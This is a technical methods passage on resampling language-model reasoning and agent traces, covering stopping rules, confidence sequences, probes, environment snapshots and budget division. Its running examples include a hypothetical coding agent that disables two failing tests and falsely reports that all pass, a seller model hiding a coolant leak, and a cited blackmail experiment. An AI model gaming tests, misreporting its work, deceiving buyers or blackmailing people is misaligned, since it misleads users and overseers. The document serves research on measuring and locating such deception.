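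A high-entropy token often has little effect on whether a solution succeeds, because most uncertain choices are between wordings that lead to the same result. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* shows a solution by GPT-4o with the success probability after each token, estimated from 529 continuations. One pivotal token, the word "negative", had a probability of 0.31, while many less likely tokens barely changed the success probability.

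The probability q of the token the model wrote is a better screen than entropy, because the token's shift cannot exceed 1 − q in either direction. A study looking for single-token shifts of more than 0.3 can therefore skip every token with a probability of 0.7 or more without missing any such shift. The probabilities must be computed under the study's sampling settings.

This screen does not work well for sentences. The same limit applies to a whole passage if q is the product of its token probabilities, but for a sentence of 20 tokens at 0.9 each, that product is only 0.12. The limit on the sentence's shift is then 0.88, which rules out almost nothing.

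## When to stop sampling, and when to cut a continuation short

Once a researcher has chosen the prefixes, they can still save compute in two ways, by drawing fewer continuations from each prefix or by generating less of each continuation. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026), a paper on answering questions by majority vote over many attempts, divides efficient sampling methods the same way. "Early stopping" can mean either. Ending a continuation once its outcome is certain leaves p_k unchanged, but ending it at a fixed length changes what p_k means. Drawing fewer continuations doesn't change what p_k means, but it requires a stopping rule that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

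### Ending a continuation whose outcome is certain

Once the car seller's reply discloses the leak to the buyer, the software can stop generating and record a disclosure, because nothing later in the reply can hide the leak. If the reply has avoided or denied the leak, the software has to generate the rest, because the reply might still admit it. The reasoning before the reply isn't enough to determine the outcome, because a model can plan to disclose the leak and then not do so.

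Stopping a continuation once its outcome is certain usually saves little, since most outcomes become certain only near the end. It saves more for outcomes that can happen at any time, such as an agent deleting a file. However, the researcher won't have the rest of the text, which might have been useful to score for something else in a later study.

### Wald's sequential test

Some prefixes need far fewer continuations than others. If the first ten continuations from a prefix all hide the leak, another forty are unlikely to change the conclusion that hiding it is the more likely ending. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to stop early in such cases while still controlling the error rate.

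Suppose a researcher wants to know whether p is 0.2 or 0.5 at some prefix, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. A reply that hides the leak is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely if p is 0.5 as if it is 0.2, and a disclosure is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. In Wald's test, the researcher multiplies these factors as the replies come in, then stops and accepts 0.5 when the product reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 0.2 when it falls to 1/19.

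On a logarithmic scale, each hidden leak adds 0.916, each disclosure subtracts 0.470, and the limits are ±2.944. Dividing the expected final total by the average change per draw gives the average sample size:

at p = 0.5: (0.95 − 0.05) × 2.944 / (0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470) ≈ 12

at p = 0.2: (0.95 − 0.05) × 2.944 / (0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916) ≈ 14

A fixed design needs about 25 continuations, with nine or more hidden leaks counting as evidence for 0.5.

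Wald's figures for the average number of draws are slightly too low for his limits, because the last draw usually overshoots the limit. The exact averages are easy to calculate here because a hidden leak counts almost exactly twice as much as a disclosure. The researcher can therefore score +2 for a hidden leak and −1 for a disclosure, and stop at a set total.

| Rule | Average draws at p = 0.2 | Average draws at p = 0.5 | Error at p = 0.2 | Error at p = 0.5 |
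|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw 25 | 25 | 25 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Stop at +6 or −6 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Stop at +7 or −7 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |

In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average, under either hypothesis, than any other test with error rates as low. Its saving over a fixed-sample test grows as the permitted error shrinks. For normally distributed data, the formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) imply that it needs on average 49% of the fixed sample at 5% error and 42% at 1%.

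The proof covers only the two hypothesised values. If the true p is about one third, the draws tend to favour neither value, and the ±7 rule takes about 26 draws on average, slightly more than the fixed design. Single runs can take much longer, so it makes sense to cap the number of draws and record "undecided" when a run reaches the cap. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes a third verdict of this kind in a tool that checks whether an AI agent has become worse after an update. The tool uses Wald's test and needed 78% fewer trials than a fixed design. This saving is larger than the theory predicts at the hypothesised values, possibly because many of the agents' true pass rates lay well beyond them.

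The test suits a binary search because each step only has to decide whether p is above or below one half. With the two hypotheses set at 0.4 and 0.6, sampling stops when one ending leads the other by eight continuations. In the car sale, the six prefixes of the binary search would then take about 85 continuations instead of 300, or about 43,000 tokens instead of 146,000. At most of these prefixes p is far from one half, so the lead builds quickly. On a plateau where p is exactly one half, each prefix would take 64 continuations on average.

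The share of hidden leaks when sampling stops is a poor estimate of p. Under the ±7 rule, sampling stops if the first four results are all hidden leaks. When p is 0.5, this happens one time in sixteen, and the estimate is then 1.00. Estimating the size of a shift as well as its location requires fresh continuations, in a number fixed beforehand.

Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, use Wald's test to stop sampling answers to a question once one answer is clearly the most common. Their method reached accuracy comparable to the usual practice of drawing 40 to 64 answers per question, with far fewer tokens. Because it doesn't have to measure how common the winning answer is, it can stop at a point where a resampling study's estimate would still be very rough.

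Running continuations in parallel can also bias the estimate. If a researcher starts 50 at once and stops when the first 20 have finished, those 20 are the shortest. In the car sale, short replies tend to be evasive, so this sample would overstate the chance of concealment. A researcher can avoid this bias by running a batch of about eight to the end, counting all of them, and then deciding whether to start another batch.

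### Checking an ordinary interval too often

The usual 95% interval is guaranteed only for a single look at a sample size chosen in advance. If researchers recompute it after every few continuations and stop once it excludes one half, each further look adds another chance of error.

Suppose p is exactly 0.5. A researcher draws 50 continuations, checks the interval, and draws 50 more if it still contains 0.5. Each check has about a 5% chance of wrongly excluding 0.5, but the chance that at least one of the two does so is 8.3%. That chance rises to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% if the researcher keeps sampling and checking indefinitely.

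If the number of checks is known in advance, a stricter threshold solves the problem. For two evenly spaced checks, using 2.18 standard errors at each instead of 1.96 brings the total false positive rate back to 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) notes that clinical trials fix the times of their checks beforehand, but that this is usually impractical for online experiments. A resampling study is closer to a clinical trial, because the researcher controls when the batches run and can easily plan three or four checks.

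A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value, so researchers can check their results as often as they like. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967. It has recently come into use in AI research, where *AV-AIVAT* (2026) applies it to matches between game-playing agents and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) to experiments on the inner workings of models.

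The second of those papers gives a simple construction that spends the 5% error allowance bit by bit. The interval after n continuations gets an allowance of

δ_n = 6 × 0.05 / (π² × n²)

and these allowances add up to 5% over all n. The half-width is then

√(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n)

This is easy to compute but wide. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes another method, which discards a candidate value of p once the evidence against it becomes too strong. For yes-or-no outcomes, one measure of that evidence is the probability of the observed results averaged over all possible values of p, divided by their probability under the candidate. The chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 for the true value is at most 1 in 20, so discarding each candidate when its ratio reaches 20 gives a 95% confidence sequence.

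| Continuations | Ordinary half-width at p̂ = 0.5 | Sequence from the ratio | Sequence from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

For a target half-width of 0.10 near p = 0.5, the ratio method needs about 280 continuations, compared with 96 in a fixed design. Confidence sequences are therefore inefficient when the goal is equal precision everywhere, but they are better for comparing p with a threshold. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a rule for a model's error rate, stopping as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. With the ratio method and a threshold of one half, sampling can stop after eight continuations if all have the same ending, or after twelve if one differs.

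### From four continuations to eight

The stopping rules in published resampling studies are simpler than Wald's. Bulut, who looked for "breakthroughs" in mathematical reasoning, counted a prefix as successful if at least three quarters of its continuations reached the right answer. With only four continuations, a prefix with a true p of 0.5 passes this test 31% of the time. Therefore, if one to three of the first four continuations succeeded, Bulut drew four more and required at least six of the eight to succeed. If every prefix had eight continuations, a prefix with p = 0.5 would pass 14% of the time.

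The actual rate under this rule is slightly higher, about 16%, because a prefix that succeeds four times out of four never gets a second batch. The saving justifies this increase. Prefixes with p near 0 or 1 mostly stop at four continuations, which leaves the rest of the budget for the uncertain ones.

Of the 148 prefixes whose samples Bulut enlarged in this way, 55 had at most two successes after eight attempts, 38 had at least six, and 55 had three to five. A separate check covered traces that reached the threshold only at the last prefix tested, where no later prefix could confirm the result. Four more continuations confirmed 13 of 16 such cases for one model and rejected the only case for the other. Across the project, the larger samples removed six apparent breakthroughs and added one, which is consistent with small samples mostly producing false alarms.

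### Giving up after twenty tokens

In their token-by-token study, Ko and colleagues stopped sampling a trace and treated it as beyond recovery once all 64 continuations had failed at each of 20 consecutive tokens.

Twenty zeros in a row represent 1,280 failed continuations, so if p was constant over the stretch, it was probably below about 0.23%. Recovery from such a low p is also rare. If p is 0.2%, at most 0.4% of the model's possible traces can return to 0.5, because half of those that did would go on to succeed.

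The rule is riskier when combined with a token cap. On the AIME problems, Ko and colleagues let base traces run to 8,192 tokens but capped continuations at 4,096. If a base trace solves a problem in 7,500 tokens and the model has no shorter route, every continuation from the early prefixes would hit the cap and count as a failure. The rule would then end the analysis after 20 tokens, even though the base trace succeeds. The paper does not report how often this happened, but anyone could check the released data for traces with correct answers whose curves end at zero.

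The rule would also work badly for rare outcomes. If a model lies in 0.1% of continuations from the start of a trace, there is a 28% chance that no continuation from the first 20 prefixes contains a lie. A study that stopped there would miss any later jump. A safer version would still sample from a few widely spaced prefixes in the rest of the trace, which adds little computation because late continuations are short.

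### Bulut's restart control

A token cap can create the appearance of a breakthrough when the remaining work becomes short enough to fit within the cap. Bulut designed a control to separate this effect from real progress.

The study ran two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 problems from the MATH benchmark, giving 178 problem-model pairs. For each pair, Bulut recorded one base trace of up to 16,384 tokens, cut it at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens, and drew four continuations from each cut. Each continuation had a budget of 1,024 tokens for further reasoning and 512 for the answer. An apparent breakthrough was the first cut with a success rate of at least 0.75, provided the next cut reached that rate too.

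The control consisted of fresh attempts from the bare prompt, with budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The advantage of a prefix of t tokens is

advantage(t) = success rate from the prefix with 1,024 more tokens − success rate of a fresh start with t + 1,024 tokens

Continuations of an 896-token prefix, for example, are compared with fresh attempts of 1,920 tokens. If they do equally well, the prefix helps no more than giving a fresh attempt 896 extra tokens. Bulut counted a breakthrough as real if the advantage was at least 0.5 and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not reach the 0.75 threshold.

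| Result | Ministral-3 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the first 16 tokens or fewer | 17 | 26 |
| Solved by a fresh start with 4,096 tokens | 33 | 4 |
| Threshold reached only at the last cut | 8 | 0 |
| Threshold reached, but no sufficient advantage | 2 | 3 |
| Breakthrough survives the control | 0 | 1 |
| Never solved | 29 | 55 |

Only 1 of the 178 pairs passed, with an advantage of 0.75 at token 896. Two others had a large enough advantage, but fresh starts with 4,096 tokens solved those problems as well. Bulut set the rules before collecting the last 98 pairs, and none of those passed.

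The fresh starts also showed why the models failed. Of the later problems that Ministral-3 could not solve at once, it solved 0% from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12% whatever the budget. The results of a capped study of Ministral-3 would therefore mostly reflect the token cap, whereas a larger cap would have made little difference for Gemma-4.

Long prefixes were still useful. Bulut looked at 13 Ministral-3 traces that reached the threshold only at the last cut. In the nine with an exact match in total tokens, continuing from the prefix beat restarting every time, by a median of 0.31. But restarting with the largest budget also reached the threshold in 11 of the 13. The prefixes mostly let the model reach the answer with fewer tokens, and seldom let it reach an answer it couldn't reach otherwise. The comparison favours the prefixes somewhat, since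 Bulut chose these traces for their successful continuations.

The figure of 1 in 178 makes real breakthroughs look rarer than the evidence supports. The 84 pairs that were never solved and the 43 solved at once could not have shown a breakthrough partway through, which leaves at most 51 pairs that could. The measurements are also coarse, because with four attempts on each side the standard error of the advantage can reach 0.35. A prefix with a true advantage of 0.5 could easily miss the margin by chance. Loosening the margin to 0.25 raised the number of pairs with an advantage from three to seven.

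Bulut lists further limits. The models were small and ran at reduced numerical precision, the problems came from one mathematics benchmark, and each pair had a single base trace. Bulut also picked problems of intermediate difficulty, so the counts do not estimate how common breakthroughs are in general. The budgets match in tokens but not in computing time. Bulut proposes repeating the experiment on a large reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of model that first prompted talk of breakthroughs.

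A shift within a trace can still be real despite the control, which tests whether the model could have done as well from a fresh start, without this prefix. The aim in a deception study is usually to find when the ending became likely in this particular trace, and an uncapped curve can show that even if fresh attempts end in a lie just as often.

### Setting a cap that does less harm

A cap on new tokens tends to make the success rate rise along the trace, even if the model makes no unusual progress, because later prefixes get later deadlines. With a limit of 1,024 new tokens, a continuation from token 500 has to finish by token 1,524, and one from token 3,000 by token 4,024. Capping the prefix and continuation together, for example at 8,192 tokens, removes this false rise. The outcome is then "correct by token 8,192" at every prefix, and its probability has no expected drift. However, this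 fixed deadline uses more tokens at the early prefixes.

Whichever cap a study uses, unfinished continuations should have their own category. Suppose that of 50 continuations from sentence 30 of the car sale, 12 hide the leak, 28 disclose it and 10 hit the cap. The estimated deception rate is 0.24 if the unfinished ones are counted as honest and 0.44 if they are counted as deceptive. Leaving them out gives 0.30, which is right only if long continuations hide the leak as often as short ones. If the range from 0.24 to 0.44 is too wide, the researcher can extend just those ten, because the text already written is still valid.

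### Forced answers and answer probabilities

Researchers can avoid most of the generation by measuring something else at each prefix.

| Measurement | Work at each prefix | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Full continuations | n continuations to the end | how often the trace would end in the outcome |
| Forced answers | n short answers | how often an immediate answer would show the outcome |
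| Answer probability | one pass over a short added phrase | the model's confidence in its immediate answer |
| Probe | a small calculation on stored internal states | the outcome that a trained classifier expects |

Forcing an answer many times still leaves sampling noise. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues avoid this noise in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) by reading the model's token probabilities directly. After each sentence, they close the reasoning, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the probability of the most likely next token. For a trace of 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, with ten added tokens per sentence, a server with caching would process fewer than 6,000 tokens. Drawing 100 full continuations per sentence would generate about 30 million tokens.

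With this method, they found that confidence usually jumps at a single sentence. In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task. They had dropped traces in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5, which removed many traces without a large jump.

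The sentences after the jump clearly matter less to the answer than those before it, but changing them can still change the answer. Scalena and colleagues describe them as having little or no effect. They altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems and then forced an answer. With 20% of the numbers after the jump altered, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it. With 50% altered, it stayed the same in 72% of runs for numbers after the jump and 27% for numbers before it.

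They acknowledge that the added phrase pushes the model to give an answer that it might have changed if it had continued. Because they track only the top answer, they can also miss a sentence that moves probability among the other answers. The method works best when the first token identifies the answer. In their data, different answers began with the same token often enough that they had to discard some traces. A free-form reply that hides a coolant leak has no such identifying token. A researcher could add the question "Will I mention the leak?" and read the probability of "yes", but that would measure the model's prediction of its own behavior.

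### Probes on internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. After training, it can make a prediction at every token without generating any text. *Reasoning Theater*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, trained probes to predict two large models' final answers to multiple-choice questions. Ending the reasoning once a probe was 95% confident avoided generating a good deal of text.

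| | MMLU (easier questions) | GPQA-Diamond (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens saved, DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 33% |
| Share of tokens saved, GPT-OSS | 61% | 26% |
| Accuracy relative to full reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 101% |
| Accuracy relative to full reasoning, GPT-OSS | 95% | 98% |

The same trick could shorten continuations in a resampling study, with the probe's prediction replacing the unwritten ending. The probe would then act as a grader, and its errors would bias p_k no matter how many continuations the researcher drew. Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge that bias, because opposite errors can cancel out in the total and still distort the estimates for individual prefixes.

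Probes are less reliable for finding the exact sentence where something changed. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the jump in confidence, using labels from their forced answers. On MATH-500, the probes fired at exactly the right sentence in 27% of traces for GPT-OSS-20B, 15% for the Gemma model and 4% for Qwen3-14B. They usually fired later, which does little harm when the goal is to save tokens but defeats the purpose of a study meant to find which sentence mattered.

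A probe can also score well by recognising hard problems. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.85 across problems but 0.50, which is chance level, among attempts at the *same* problem. In a separate set of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, predicting each attempt's success from the success rate of the other attempts at that problem gave an AUROC of 0.87. Bulut tested only the first 512 tokens, so probes that read later tokens may do better. A resampling study follows a single problem, so the only useful test of a probe is whether it can distinguish between attempts, or between points, within that problem.

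Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, train the model itself to predict both the final score and the number of tokens still to come, using spare entries in its output layer. It makes these predictions at every token without an extra pass. They use the predictions to decide which partial solutions to continue, which improves accuracy by up to 12% over majority voting with the same or less compute on average.

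For a resampling study, the length forecast could be as useful as the score forecast, since it would predict which prefixes will use the most tokens. The score forecast's training target comes from a learned verifier, so it inherits the verifier's errors. Training also changes the model, although a penalty discourages it from moving away from the original, so the forecasts describe a slightly different model from the one under study.

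The substitutes are most useful for deciding where to draw full continuations. In a trace of 400 sentences, a researcher could read the answer probability after every sentence, then draw 100 continuations from each of 20 prefixes instead of all 400. Ten of these would be the prefixes just before and after the five largest jumps. The other ten would be evenly spaced, to catch changes that an immediate answer does not reveal.

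## Which long agent traces can be analysed

An agent trace alternates between text the model writes and replies from tools, such as a file listing, a web page or a test result. To resample from the middle of a trace, a researcher needs the text of the prefix and must also restore the files, installed programs and accounts that the tools act on to their state at that point. Each continuation then has to make its own tool calls until the task ends.

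Suppose a coding agent works for 200 steps on a program with failing tests. At each step it writes 500 tokens and makes one tool call, which takes five seconds and returns another 500 tokens. The agent then reports that all the tests pass, although it has disabled two of them. A researcher wants to know when the false report became likely.

### What the environment adds to the bill

Continuations from evenly spread cuts run for 100 steps on average. The table compares a cut after every step with eight cuts spaced 25 steps apart.

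| | Every step, 50 samples each | Eight prefixes, 20 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 10,000 | 160 |
| Generated tokens | 500 million | 8 million |
| Tool calls | 1 million | 16,000 |
| Tool time, one call after another | 58 days | 22 hours |
| Input tokens, counting repeats | 133 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Tokens for a grader that reads whole episodes | 2 billion | 32 million |

The input figure is large because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, the eight-prefix study would cost about $16 for output and $107 for cached input. Without caching, the input would cost over $1,000.

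Real agents use tokens in much the same way. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns coding agents to earlier steps of a failed attempt. It reports total steps and tokens for a single pass over the 113 programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. Dividing those totals gives the averages below.

| Model | Steps per attempt | Tokens per attempt, input and output | Tokens per step |
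|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53 | 3.1 million | 58,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 115 | 10.2 million | 89,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 129 | 12.9 million | 100,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 | 16.6 million | 122,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 148 | 17.0 million | 115,000 |

Resampling one trace at eight prefixes with 20 continuations each takes as many steps as 80 full attempts. For a typical DeepSWE trace, that is about 70% of the work of running the whole benchmark once.

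Running continuations in parallel shortens the wait without lowering the total cost. With 100 sandboxes (isolated machines for the agent), the 58 days of tool time would take about 14 hours. Liu and colleagues gave each DeepSWE attempt two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, so running 100 at once would need 200 processors and 800 gigabytes.

Grading can also take longer than for a short reply. A grader model that reads each finished episode processes four times as many tokens as the agent generated. A program can check for the false report with far less compute by comparing the final message with the state of the test files. If the outcome depends on running a test suite, the suite's running time is added for every continuation, and unreliable tests add noise.

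### What eight prefixes can detect

With 20 continuations, an estimate near 0.5 has a half-width of 0.22. A planned comparison between two neighbouring prefixes has 80% power to detect a shift of about 0.43. If the researcher tests all seven neighbouring pairs with a Bonferroni correction, the detectable shift rises to about 0.54. The eight-prefix design can therefore find one large, lasting change, such as a rise from 0.2 to 0.75, and locate it to within 25 steps.

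Pooling the first four prefixes and the last four gives 80 continuations on each side. If the probability is roughly flat within each half of the trace, this is enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 between the halves, which is smaller than the design can reliably detect between neighbouring prefixes. The design will miss most shifts of 0.2 between neighbouring prefixes and any change that reverses between two cuts.

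Following up on a large shift takes fewer calls than sampling every step from the start. Suppose the shift lies between steps 112 and 137. Locating it by bisection takes about five more prefixes, or 7,500 tool calls at 20 continuations per prefix. Confirming it with 100 fresh continuations on each side of the identified step takes another 15,000. Including the original 16,000, the total is about 4% of the million calls in the dense design.

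It makes sense to add a cut or two inside the reasoning of the first step, because an agent can settle on a plan before it uses any tool. Evenly spaced cuts would then show only a curve that is already high.

### What the outcome probability means for an agent

The chance of an ending now depends on two things at each cut, the model's context h_k and the state of the environment e_k:

p_k = P(outcome | h_k, e_k)

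The quantity p_k averages over chance in the model's text and in the tools' replies. If a tool always gives the same reply to the same call, reading the reply cannot shift p_k, because the reply was fixed once the agent made the call. Suppose the coding agent writes a bug at step 40 and runs deterministic tests at step 60, which fail. If failing tests make a false report more likely, part of the rise in p_k will appear at step 40, when the agent wrote the bug, and none will appear when it reads the failure message.

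A large shift in an agent trace is therefore weaker evidence of a decision to deceive than one in a single piece of reasoning, because the step may only have led the agent into a situation where it tends to lie. Reading the steps before and after the shift can help tell these cases apart. Fixing the bug by hand and resampling from there can also help, though hand edits have the problems described earlier.

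### Snapshots, replays and simulated tools

How a researcher rebuilds the environment affects what the estimate measures.

| Method | What it requires | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of disk and memory | a sandbox that can save both | the real environment, from the recorded state |
| Snapshot of the disk only | no program left running between steps | the same, under that restriction |
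| Running the recorded actions again | tools that behave the same way each time | traces whose replay succeeds |
| Reusing recorded tool replies | continuations that repeat the recorded calls | continuations that stay close to the base trace |
| Simulated tools | a program or model that imitates the tools | the agent's behavior in the simulation |

Liu and colleagues save the disk after every turn and pair it with the agent's context at that moment. They store only what changed since the previous turn, and each continuation writes to its own layer so that continuations can't interfere with one another. They cut traces only between turns, not between tool calls within a turn, because the model has already issued all of the turn's calls and no context matches the disk partway through.

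A disk snapshot is complete only if nothing important remains in memory, so the agents are not allowed to start background processes. *TenonAgent* (2026) similarly rebuilds a sandbox between actions only if later actions don't depend on background services, open network connections or interactive sessions left by earlier ones. Otherwise, the system keeps the sandbox running. An agent that starts a web server at step 30 and tests it until step 200 would violate these conditions for most of its trace.

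Saving memory as well removes the restriction and takes little time. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured two virtual-machine sandboxes that save both. One took 0.84 seconds to save a state and 0.64 seconds to restore it, and the other took 1.07 and 0.42 seconds. Even at 0.64 seconds each, restoring the state for 10,000 continuations one after another would take under two hours, which is negligible compared with 58 days of tool calls.

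Neither kind of snapshot can restore the outside world. Websites change, logins expire, and emails stay sent. *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents inevitably made different tool calls after a restore, and that the mechanisms that normally catch duplicates missed them. If step 150 of a trace sends a payment, 20 continuations from step 140 could send 20 slightly different payments. A researcher has to replace such services with harmless copies before recording the base trace, because swapping them in afterwards changes the environment the agent responds to.

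A researcher without snapshots can reset the environment and replay the recorded actions up to the cut. *DeltaBox* measured 14.2 seconds for a restore that copied files, restarted the agent and repeated earlier actions. In the 200-step example, repeating 100 calls would take more than eight minutes. Replaying the prefix for every continuation would double the number of tool calls. Rebuilding each prefix once and then copying the sandbox avoids most of the extra calls.

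Replays can also drift from the recorded trace. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that this could happen because, for example, a window opened later than in the recording. The study retried each replay up to three times and excluded the cases that still could not be replayed, leaving 83 failed attempts to analyse.

Another kind of replay answers each tool call with the reply stored from the base trace instead of running the tool. That works only while the continuation makes the same calls. Liu and colleagues checked how often 248 coding attempts could reuse a state from an earlier attempt. Only 2 (0.8%) matched on the exact history, partly because timestamps, temporary file names and similar details differed. The files on disk matched in 36.7% of the attempts. Most continuations would therefore very soon make a call that has no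 stored reply. Dropping those continuations would bias p_k towards the ending of the base trace, because the remaining ones behaved like the base trace.

Stored replies work better for tools that only read from a fixed collection, such as a search over saved documents. The researcher can then answer new queries from the same collection instead of relying on the recorded replies.

**Simulated tools.** A language model can write plausible replies to any call, so nothing has to be restored, but the estimate then describes how the agent behaves in the simulation. A simulator that always reports success would never put the coding agent under pressure to hide a failure. One whose replies contradict the agent's earlier file changes might lead the agent to suspect that it is being tested. The two environments can be compared by drawing 100 continuations in each from a few prefixes. Where the outcome's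 probability is near one half, this would reveal a difference of about 0.2 but miss smaller ones.

### Studies that have branched agent episodes

The best-known resampling study of an agent scenario, the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues, avoided the restoration problem. The prompt contains all the emails, and the model sends its own by writing them in its reply. No tool returns output before the outcome is known, so a text prefix is enough. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models, the largest being DeepSeek-R1, and drew 100 continuations per sentence. They name the amount of computation required as the method's main limitation and suggest choosing positions more selectively.

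*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) comes closest to a full resampling study with working tools. It restores the exact environment at chosen steps of failed episodes and measures how often fresh continuations succeed. It also tests up to four steps per episode that a judge had blamed for the failure, drawing 16 continuations just before and just after each. To find the largest drop in success rate, it bisects the episode and fits a curve that can only stay level or fall.

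The fitted curve keeps random fluctuations from counting as real drops. It also assumes that the agent never recovers, even briefly. If the success probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and climbs back to 0.5 before the final failure, the fitted curve averages out part of that movement. The study also reports the raw values, so readers can look for such cases.

Its "point of no return" is the earliest tested step at which a one-sided 95% upper bound on the success probability, estimated from up to 24 continuations, falls below 0.15. With the Wilson formula, 16 failures in 16 continuations meet this criterion, giving a bound of 0.145, but a single success in 24 keeps the bound above 0.15. The label means that success has become unlikely, though an agent past this point might still recover one time in ten.

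*Lost in Recovery* measured whether an agent succeeded at least once in five attempts after returning to a chosen step. This measure is useful for comparing recovery methods, but five attempts give only a rough estimate of the probability of success from any one step.

Liu and colleagues also provide evidence, although they aimed to solve tasks rather than estimate probabilities. In their main method, the model reads the test results of a failed attempt, picks a step to return to, and writes a better next action. The success rate after this help isn't p_k, because the agent would rarely have written that action itself. They also ran a version without the help, in which GPT-5.6 Luna continued from the chosen step.

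The 183 unaided continuations raised the share of solved tasks to 49.6%. The paper gives two baselines for a single attempt, 42.5% and 46.0%, so the continuations recovered between 7% and 12% of the failed tasks. Four fresh attempts per task solved 68.1%, recovering about 45% of the failed tasks. Most of the failed attempts seem to have lost much of their chance of success before the step chosen for the return, probably in part because the model was instructed to prefer late steps where possible.

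*Davinci-Tool* (2026) also restores the environment and tries several alternative decisions at a fork. It samples each alternative at temperature 1.0 and then continues greedily. This shows which decision leads to a better ending if the agent always takes its most likely token from then on. If the tools are deterministic, each decision has only one ending, so the method can't show how likely that ending is under ordinary sampling.

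### Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher who wants to explain one incident can use the whole sample budget on that trace. A claim about how an agent behaves in general requires several traces, and more continuations per prefix cannot replace them. For example, if the outcome probability halfway through a task varies between traces with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over four traces has a standard error of at least 0.10, even with unlimited continuations from each.

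The best division depends on two variances and two costs. Let V_b be the variance of the true outcome probability between traces, and V_w the average sampling variance of one continuation, p(1 − p). With R traces and n continuations from one prefix in each,

variance of the average = (V_b + V_w/n) / R

If a base trace costs C_t and a continuation costs C_c, the budget is

B = R × (C_t + n × C_c)

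Solving the budget for R and substituting it into the variance gives

variance × B = V_b × C_t + V_w × C_c + n × V_b × C_c + V_w × C_t / n

Only n × V_b × C_c and V_w × C_t / n depend on n. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best n = √(V_w / V_b) × √(C_t / C_c)

In the example, a base trace takes 200 tool calls and a continuation from the middle takes 100. If the average probability is 0.5, V_b is 0.04, V_w is 0.21, and the best n is about 3. This is far below the usual 50 or 100 because a new trace takes only twice as many tool calls as another continuation and adds much more information about the average.

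The best n changes if suitable traces are hard to find. If only 1% of runs end in the false report, each usable base trace takes about 100 runs, or 20,000 tool calls, and the best n is about 32. The table shows the standard error of the average for both cases, with a budget of 100,000 calls when any run is usable and a million when only 1% are.

| Continuations per trace | Traces, any run usable | Standard error | Traces, 1% of runs usable | Standard error |
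|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 0.027 | 49 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.023 | 49 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 83 | 0.027 | 47 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 45 | 0.033 | 45 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 19 | 0.048 | 40 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.068 | 33 | 0.036 |

The error changes slowly around the best value, so rough estimates of the variances from a pilot are good enough. The variance of the estimates across traces includes sampling noise, so V_b is that variance minus the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). The pilot needs at least two continuations per trace, because a single one can't separate the two variances.

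Adding prefixes lowers the best n further. If a study samples from eight prefixes in every trace, one more continuation per prefix takes eight times as much compute, and the best n falls by a factor of √8. In the example with common outcomes, it falls to about one. The résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues uses this design, with many traces and one continuation per sentence. Their blackmail experiment suits questions about individual sentences, which take more than one continuation to answer.

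Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, divide a training budget between new tasks and the steps of existing attempts. They favour places where further continuations are likely to include both successes and failures. If the success probability is v, the chance that m continuations include both is

1 − vᵐ − (1 − v)ᵐ

When a prefix has success rate v, the probability that four independent continuations include both a success and a failure is 0.88 at v = 0.5 but only 0.19 at v = 0.05. In one set of question-answering experiments, many prefixes had success rates near 0 or 1 and so provided little contrast for training.

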